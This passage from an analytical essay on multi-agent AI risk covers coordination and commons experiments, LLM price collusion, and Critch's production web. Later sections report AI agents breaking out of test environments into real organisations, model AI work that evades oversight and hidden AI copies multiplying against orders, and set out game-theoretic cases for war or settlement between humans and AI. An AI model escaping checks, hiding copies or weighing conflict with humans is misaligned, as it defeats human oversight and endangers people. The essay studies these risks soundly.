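Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination by training one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and are long out of date, but more capable models would also block the road if they kept strictly to their own country's rules.

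Identical agents have the opposite problem. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, asked two copies of a model to collect eight coloured balls in ten steps without communicating. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. When the model's answers had no random variation, the pair never finished. They chose the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one the leader and the other the follower made no difference, because the names did not specify which agent should take which ball.

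Random choices help, but only up to a point. If N agents choose independently among K tasks, all with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different tasks is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

For two agents and eight balls, this is 87.5% at each step. For five agents and five tasks, it is less than 4%.

Yuan and colleagues found a simple remedy. They told each agent to work out from the shared scene how the team should divide the work, and then to take the part that matched its role. Across all their tests with such targets, these teams succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for teams whose members tried to predict one another.

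Shared mistakes are harder to detect when agents check each other's work. If five copies of one model review the plans for a bridge and all miss the same load, the engineer receives five confident approvals. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that an operator may not be able to tell such a shared failure from genuine agreement.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the story about solar panels on farmland, described a larger failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The failure begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software turns out to do most of the managers' work, and companies that do not use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another because they can make deals faster that way. Within a few years, they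 have replaced nearly all their staff, who receive generous retirement packages.

Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. Human banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the boards can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Eventually the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

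In the production web, a company that refuses to automate loses its customers to one that automates, much as the bookkeeping service that taught its clients lost ground to its rival. A plot usually fails if the police arrest the plotters, but the production web has no plotters. In Critch's versions of the story, software replaces either the managers or the engineers first, and banks either drop out or automate themselves, but the ending is the same.

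Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that friend alone. Critch therefore recommends both reducing the competitive pressure on companies and giving AI systems a strong preference against pushing humans aside.

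The end of the story goes beyond the peaceful baseline. The companies' real objectives are no longer what anyone intended, and their facilities are too well defended for people to shut down. One fast version includes slanted news and armed drones sent to reluctant leaders. Without these elements, the companies would close when a government told them to.

A government whose citizens depended on the companies could still give them smaller orders, such as to leave farmland alone or keep accounts that auditors can follow. In Critch's story, competition between countries undermines rules like these. The peaceful version of the production web therefore depends on governments failing to agree on rules, and a story cannot establish how likely that is.

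### Experiments with a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test that uses the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river, all with the same arithmetic. Five copies of a language model each decided privately how much to take, then saw what the others had taken and discussed it. The instructions explained the rules without encouraging cooperation or greed. A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months.

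GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, succeeding in 53.3% of its runs. Many smaller models emptied the lake in the first month. When the researchers stopped the better models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. When they added a reminder of what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, groups survived four months longer on average. They meant the reminder to encourage moral reasoning, but it also gave the agents the exact limit, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it.

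These models also did badly when asked individually how much to take, choosing a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) likewise attributes most GovSim failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about competent agents, and all the models tested are now obsolete.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) repeated the fishery game with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. In half of the runs, the agents could only talk. In the other half, they could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the laws that passed took effect. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds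 without any agent starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch | Five agents need | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped when there were enough fish. But each percentage comes from only 40 runs, and after Rehm corrected for six comparisons, the p-value was 0.21, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Laws made little or no difference when fish were scarce.

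On the smallest lake, a group had to find extra resources, lose members or let someone starve. Across all three lakes, about 17% of the laws agents proposed would have exiled a named member, and fewer than 2% of these passed. Rehm then replayed the vote on a single exile law many times. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later round. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate this difference.

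Letting the models reason longer before acting raised survival on the smallest lake to 27.5%, and so did starting the group with a reserve of 100 units. But all 11 successful groups that reasoned longer had removed members, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with a reserve kept all five. An analyst who measured only survival without starvation would have missed this difference.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used electricity instead of fish. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each ran a household that produced and used power and could draw on a shared reserve. The reserve replenished itself, fastest when it was partly full. Each agent had instructions to protect its own supply and could not communicate or see what the others took.

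All three models preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed the fastest rate of replenishment. When demand was 20% higher than that rate, they overdrew the reserve. Their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and by the fifth to seventh round it had fallen below the level at which it replenished fastest. The same agents had less power later in the run.

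Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that perfectly selfish agents would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The language models behaved as if they valued future rounds much less. They failed partly through lack of foresight, so better models with the same selfish instructions might preserve the reserve.

Remedies other than conversation can also work. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim without talking, and agents using their method of dividing the work achieved a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict each other.

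### Prices that stay high

The same patience that protects a lake can hurt customers. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs them $1, to a total of 100 customers a day. If both charge $2, each sells 50 lamps and makes $50 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $1.90 wins every customer and makes $90 that day. If its rival responds and the price falls to $1.10, each shop makes $5 a day from then on. Over ten days, the shop that cut its price makes $135, but it would have made $500 if both had stayed at $2. Two patient shops can therefore keep the price at $2 without communicating.

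In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs simpler than language models, learning by trial and error, could settle on prices above the competitive level, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. Fish and colleagues then asked whether language models would do the same without being told to collude. Their experiments and others suggest that the models can, according to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

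Instructions strongly affect the prices that agents set. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) states that a prompt stressing long-run profit generally leads to higher prices in a game with two sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents generally weakened this effect, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model could follow the larger one's price. Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of the product.

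That result is encouraging for regulators if companies give the instruction, but each shop in the example would lose $45 a day by doing so. Evidence from German petrol stations suggests what happens when nobody requires companies to give it. Many stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The algorithms set prices for real drivers, though they were not language models.

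### How to judge such a test

An experiment is evidence about the peaceful baseline only if the agents had no hostile intent. Their instructions alone cannot establish this, since agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Researchers have to examine what the agents wrote and did. For example, Piatti and colleagues noticed that agents who overfished usually avoided discussing it. If those agents also lied about their plans, the fish stock collapsed partly because of deception.

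The wording of the instructions may also have created the rivalry. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each agent to look after its own supply, so a useful comparison would tell each one to keep the whole neighbourhood supplied. In Rehm's replayed votes, a single sentence raised the rate at which agents approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Results this sensitive depend on the wording as much as on the model. A rivalry created by the prompt can still be realistic, because real companies tell their software to make money.

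Researchers should also test each agent alone. If an agent managing the lake by itself also empties it, the problem is incompetence and has little to do with groups. Großmann describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues that compared individual agents with groups, using models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The groups were better at reaching business goals and worse at following the principles, a difference that researchers would miss by testing only one agent. Bajaj and colleagues, whose work Großmann also cites, substantially changed group decisions by changing only the order in which agents spoke.

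If a failure disappears once the agents can talk or make rules, that is a reason to let them do so. A failure that persists deserves more concern, but the resource may be the cause. On Rehm's smallest lake, the catch alone could not have fed five agents under any law, and a reserve did more to keep groups together than the ability to make laws.

Nobody in these experiments eats the fish, so harm to people has to be inferred. Piatti and colleagues suggest adding human players. Under the peaceful baseline, those players could set a catch limit and the agents would keep to it. The fish stock's survival would then depend on whether the humans noticed the decline by the second month, when a limit of 6 tons each would still let the lake refill.

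## Putting conflict back in

Human players could save the imaginary lake only because the agents would keep to a catch limit. If one agent hid part of its catch, a limit of 6 tons each might no longer let the fish stock recover. An analyst removes part of the peaceful baseline and works through the case again to find out how much a conclusion depends on good behaviour.

### One clause at a time

The baseline has four clauses for AI systems and two for humans. To relax the assumption, an analyst deletes one clause, keeps the other five and records whether the earlier result still holds.

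The bakery pays the former translator no more than $0.50 an hour. If AI systems could lie to gain power, the cost of a machine-made loaf would not change, and neither would the cost of her labour. But if people could smash the ovens, bakeries would need her again until somebody rebuilt them.

| Earlier result | What the analyst now allows | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall towards the cost of computing | AI systems deceive people to gain power | Survives |
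| Wages fall towards the cost of computing | Humans attack machines | Weakens while the damage lasts |
| Weapons pose almost no risk of extinction | AI systems use force | Becomes doubtful, though RAND's scenarios also need deception |
| A legitimate order stops AI from multiplying | AI systems evade correction | Fails |
| Governments need citizens less but still face elections | Humans use AI as a weapon | Gets worse, because AI-controlled police can crush protests |
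| Honest agents empty a lake | AI systems evade correction | Survives, and a catch limit becomes less reliable |

Deleting one clause at a time can still make the world look too safe. RAND's extinction scenarios require both force and deception, so they would remain impossible if only the clause against force or only the clause against deception were deleted. Six clauses can be kept or deleted in 64 combinations, and few analysts will work through them all. It makes sense to start with pairs in which one kind of misbehaviour helps the other, such as deception that hides preparations for an attack.

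### Break-ins without hostile intent

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

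METR's finding suggests that agents can break the baseline without hostile intent. Agents that escape a supposedly isolated test are evading a restriction, whether they want to hurt a company or only to learn how a test works.

The incidents are weak evidence of how often an AI accountant or delivery planner would do the same, because the agents were taking hacking tests, some of which were badly set up.

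### When some of the work evades oversight

Obedience can also vary by degree. The research group EleutherAI modelled the AI labour that goes into making the next generation of AI. The model distinguishes cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, from uncooperative work, which makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to produce successors like themselves. Well-behaved systems or people sometimes do uncooperative work by mistake, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

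A simplified version with round numbers shows how the model works. Suppose that 10% of cooperative work leaks in each generation, that uncooperative work reproduces itself, and that people catch and fix half of the total. If q is the uncooperative share, the next generation's share is

0.5 × (0.1 × (1 − q) + q)

The share of uncooperative work settles at about 9%. If people fix only a quarter of the total, it settles at about 23%, and if they fix nothing, it eventually reaches 100%.

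In the full model, detection has to keep up with AI systems that become more complicated and sometimes try to avoid it. On EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. It passes 10%, a danger line that EleutherAI admits is somewhat arbitrary, when AI does about ten times as much development work as people. Either halving the leakage or making detection and repair three to six times as effective would keep the share just under that line.

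The model has no moment at which humans hand over control. Observed misbehaviour usually rises along with actual misbehaviour, but for every safe path there is a dangerous one that looks almost the same. An inspector who waits for an unmistakable warning may therefore wait too long.

These percentages are rough. EleutherAI assumes that all the misbehaviour developers now find spreads to later systems, though it says this is not yet true. The model also leaves out policy responses and open conflict, so it becomes less reliable as the uncooperative share grows.

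Even a small share of disobedient AIs can defeat a rule that depends on obedience. Suppose a government orders 100 million AI copies to stop multiplying. If 95 million obey, while 5 million hide and double in number every year, there are 160 million hidden copies after five years. Lo and Zhao's extinction results, which assume that AI multiplies without permission, then become relevant again. Inspectors could keep the number of hidden copies steady by removing half of them each year, but only if they could find them.

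### Why the weaker side might strike first

The main objection to assuming peace is that the changes predicted under that assumption would alter the incentive to keep it. If humans lose their wages, skills and influence over the state, they will be in a worse position to fight in 20 years than they are now, so they may decide to fight while they can still win.

War is puzzling if both sides are rational. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine a war in which humans and AI are equally likely to win and 20% of all resources would be destroyed. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split of the resources that gives each more than 40%.

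*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states may fight anyway. First, they may hide or exaggerate their strength to bargain harder. Before their war in 1904, for example, Russia underestimated Japan's army, and Japan could not correct this by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have made victory less likely. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can force it to comply.

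Suppose humans and AI have 1 unit of resources to divide now and another unit to divide later. If humans fight now, they have a 0.8 chance of winning and controlling everything in both periods. Each side loses 0.1 per period to the war, so humans can expect 0.7 per period, or 1.4 in total.

If humans wait, their chance of winning falls to 0.2. AI could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a fight, so it would concede at most 0.3. Even if humans received the whole unit now, peace would give them at most 1.3, which is less than the 1.4 they can expect from fighting now. So no bargain that AI would later keep can prevent the fight.

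Both sides would nevertheless prefer a deal that gave humans 0.75 in each period. Humans would receive 1.5 in total, and AI would receive 0.5 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from a war now. But in the second period AI could expect 0.7 by fighting, so it would not settle for 0.25, and humans can foresee this. A treaty wouldn't help because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, there would be no court left in which to sue if one side broke a promise not to destroy the other.

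More generally, if humans have a chance p of winning now and q of winning later, and war costs each side c per period, humans fight when

2 × (p − c) > 1 + q + c

A slower loss of power can prevent the war. If humans' later chance of winning fell only to 0.4, AI would concede up to 0.5, and peace could be worth 1.5. The prospect of a more destructive war can also prevent it. If c were 0.2, fighting would be worth 1.2 and peace up to 1.4.

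In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. It may do so even if it understands its rival's motives perfectly and doesn't expect to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power partly because a stronger Russia could press its interests in the Balkans without attacking Germany. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced that promise.

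Humans in the example would have the same reason to break the peace even if AI never used force. Suppose AI outbids people for land and energy until people are left with 0.3 of the resources. The calculation for humans is unchanged, but they are now the only side with a reason to break the peace.

If AI also never evades correction, humans don't need a war, because they can switch it off. But doing so may harm them more as they come to depend on AI for food and medicine. People who expect to be too afraid to switch it off later have a reason to do it early.

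Small concessions can create the same difficulty when they change the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Allowing AI to build a large power station might likewise be reasonable in itself and still strengthen AI in every later negotiation.

Surprise attacks can also leave no room for a stable peace. Fearon shows that this happens when the advantage of striking first exceeds both sides' combined costs of war. If AI would win 70% of the time by attacking first and 40% of the time by defending, and war costs each side 0.1, the advantage of 0.3 exceeds the combined costs of 0.2, so at least one side always does better by attacking. Fearon thought such extreme cases were rare, and that an advantage for the attacker usually makes war more likely by narrowing the range of acceptable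 deals. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism underlies Fearon's three commitment problems, which involve rising rivals, surprise attacks and strategic territory.

The argument applies to human governments too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that states face a significant risk of going to war before one of them develops superintelligence. Such a war could start even if every AI system obeyed its operator, so the clause against humans using AI as a weapon may be as hard to maintain as the clauses for AI.

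### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein want to make peace self-enforcing by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights. Under present law AI systems are property, and a company will usually want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's, so that system has little to lose by resisting.

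The analysis starts from a game in which humans and AI can each attack or ignore the other. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

With enforceable contracts, humans and AI can trade instead of attacking each other. AI might supply a vaccine in exchange for computing power. Each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce and gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking, so peace is the better choice as long as each side expects the other to keep trading.

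The calculation treats later gains as worth the same as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed for trade to beat attack. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. Trade beats attack only if the reduction is below 0.06% per exchange. That limit is about 20% a year for parties that trade every day, but only about 0.7% a year for parties that trade once a month.

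The model also gives the attacker no income beyond 5,000, while the traders go on earning. An AI that had seized every factory could presumably keep running them. In Fearon's model, by contrast, the winner controls the disputed resources in every later period. The attacker then gives up only what the other side would have contributed, so an AI's loss from attacking depends on how much humans would have contributed.

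In the two-period example, suppose trade adds an amount g to the total in each period, and war would end trade. Humans could then get up to 1 + g now and 0.3 + g later, so a peaceful deal is possible if g is more than 0.05. But AI might use its later strength to push humans down to 0.1, which is what they could expect from fighting then. In that case, g would have to be more than 0.3. Peace therefore requires much larger gains from trade if AI won't share them.

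Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing valuable to offer. They think comparative advantage could keep human work useful long after AI is better at everything, but the wage ceiling limits how much that work would be worth to AI. They also mention that if AI runs short of something people need to survive, such as energy, the resources that keep people alive could be worth more to it than their work.

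There is some evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, the people in these studies could not build machines to replace their trading partners.

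Rights would also make AI richer, and it could use the money to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein think rights matter mainly for moderately powerful AI. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights, and stronger systems would ignore the incentives that rights create. A moderately powerful system could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needs peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their abilities secret.

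Property rights for AI would also change who benefits from peace, because AI systems that saved and reinvested might own a growing share of the economy. If such rights raised the probability of peace from 0.6 to 0.8 but also raised the residual risk from 0.3 to 0.4, the overall risk in the earlier example would stay at 0.46.

### What a settlement would be worth

An AI may prefer a settlement to a war and still offer poor terms. No rational side accepts less than it could get by fighting. If AI were certain to win but would lose 2% of the world's resources by fighting, it would concede at most 2%.

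People now use far more than 2% of the world's land. If eight billion people lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, they would occupy about 4% of it. Farming uses about a third. A settlement at 2% might keep some people alive in comfort, but it could not support today's population with today's methods.

Economic growth could improve the terms, since 2% of an economy 100 times as large is twice what the world produces now. But people would need food before the growth arrived, and the supply of land would not increase with output. An AI that planned to expand into space might also value the Earth's resources most in the early years, because every delay would reduce how much of space it could eventually reach.

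Humans could ask for more if they could make war more damaging for AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI more than people. The threat would work only if AI could neither disable the system nor stockpile enough chips beforehand.

A negotiated settlement can prevent extinction and still leave most people worse off than today. Anyone who argues for building AI quickly because negotiation is possible should compare the likely settlement with the present as well as with war.

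The "parable of the bees" supports a more hopeful view. In it, some clever bees in 10,000 BC foresee that humans will become very powerful and worry that humans will wipe them out. They are right about humans' power, but they overlook pollination, which gives humans a reason to keep bees alive. Mutual benefit can protect animals even from predators. Gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because they catch rodents more easily near the monkeys.

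The parable is part of a wider argument that powerful species mostly cooperate with weaker ones, avoid them or ignore them. Humans could probably exterminate jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. Greater ability makes it easier for AI to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid one, so it doesn't by itself make destruction more likely.

Humans protect bees partly because nobody has found a cheaper way to pollinate crops. Farmers relied on horses too, until they bought tractors. A highly capable AI might invent a replacement for whatever humans supplied. Counting peaceful relationships also proves little if most involve species that have nothing humans want. The relevant cases are those in which humans wanted the same land as another species, and many of them ended badly for that species.

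Even if humans survived the way kept bees do, they would be disempowered, because beekeepers decide where the hives stand and how much honey to take.

### Where lawful opposition helps

The baseline allowed lawful opposition, but many of the calculations left it out. Including it reduces several of the harms, because residents can reserve electricity for homes, a state can tax the owners of machines, and people can limit the catch from the lake.

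Lawful opposition is less effective when several governments have to act together, as they would to tax capital. It would also do little to prevent loss of purpose, because people could vote to reserve some jobs for humans but could not make those jobs necessary.

Lawful opposition can also make war less likely by slowing the shift in power. In the two-period example, a limit on AI's growth that kept humans' later chance of winning at 0.4 instead of 0.2 would make a peaceful deal possible. AI would gain too, since it could expect only 0.2 in total from a war now but at least 0.5 from waiting under the limit. Fearon likewise notes that a rising state may have a reason to restrict its own strength to avoid an attack.

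Salib and Goldstein suggest rules of this kind that would bar AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from buying weapons or political influence. AI systems might also have to record what they used computing power for. The fine for a violation would depend on how much power the AI system could gain from it, since buying a weapon does no damage until somebody uses it. Fines could deter AI systems only if the systems had property to lose, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein give for granting them rights.

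The limits have to be set early, while people can still enforce them, and inspectors have to be able to detect violations. If AI could ignore a rule in the second period, the rule would not change what humans expected in the first.

Restrictions can also be too strict. If an AI with goals of its own expects people to keep tightening the rules until it can achieve nothing, it becomes the side with reason to fear the later peace and strike early. Salib and Goldstein warn that excessive penalties could make it impossible for AI systems to trade productively. Restrictions would be safer if they left AI systems enough gain from trade to do better by obeying the law than by fighting.
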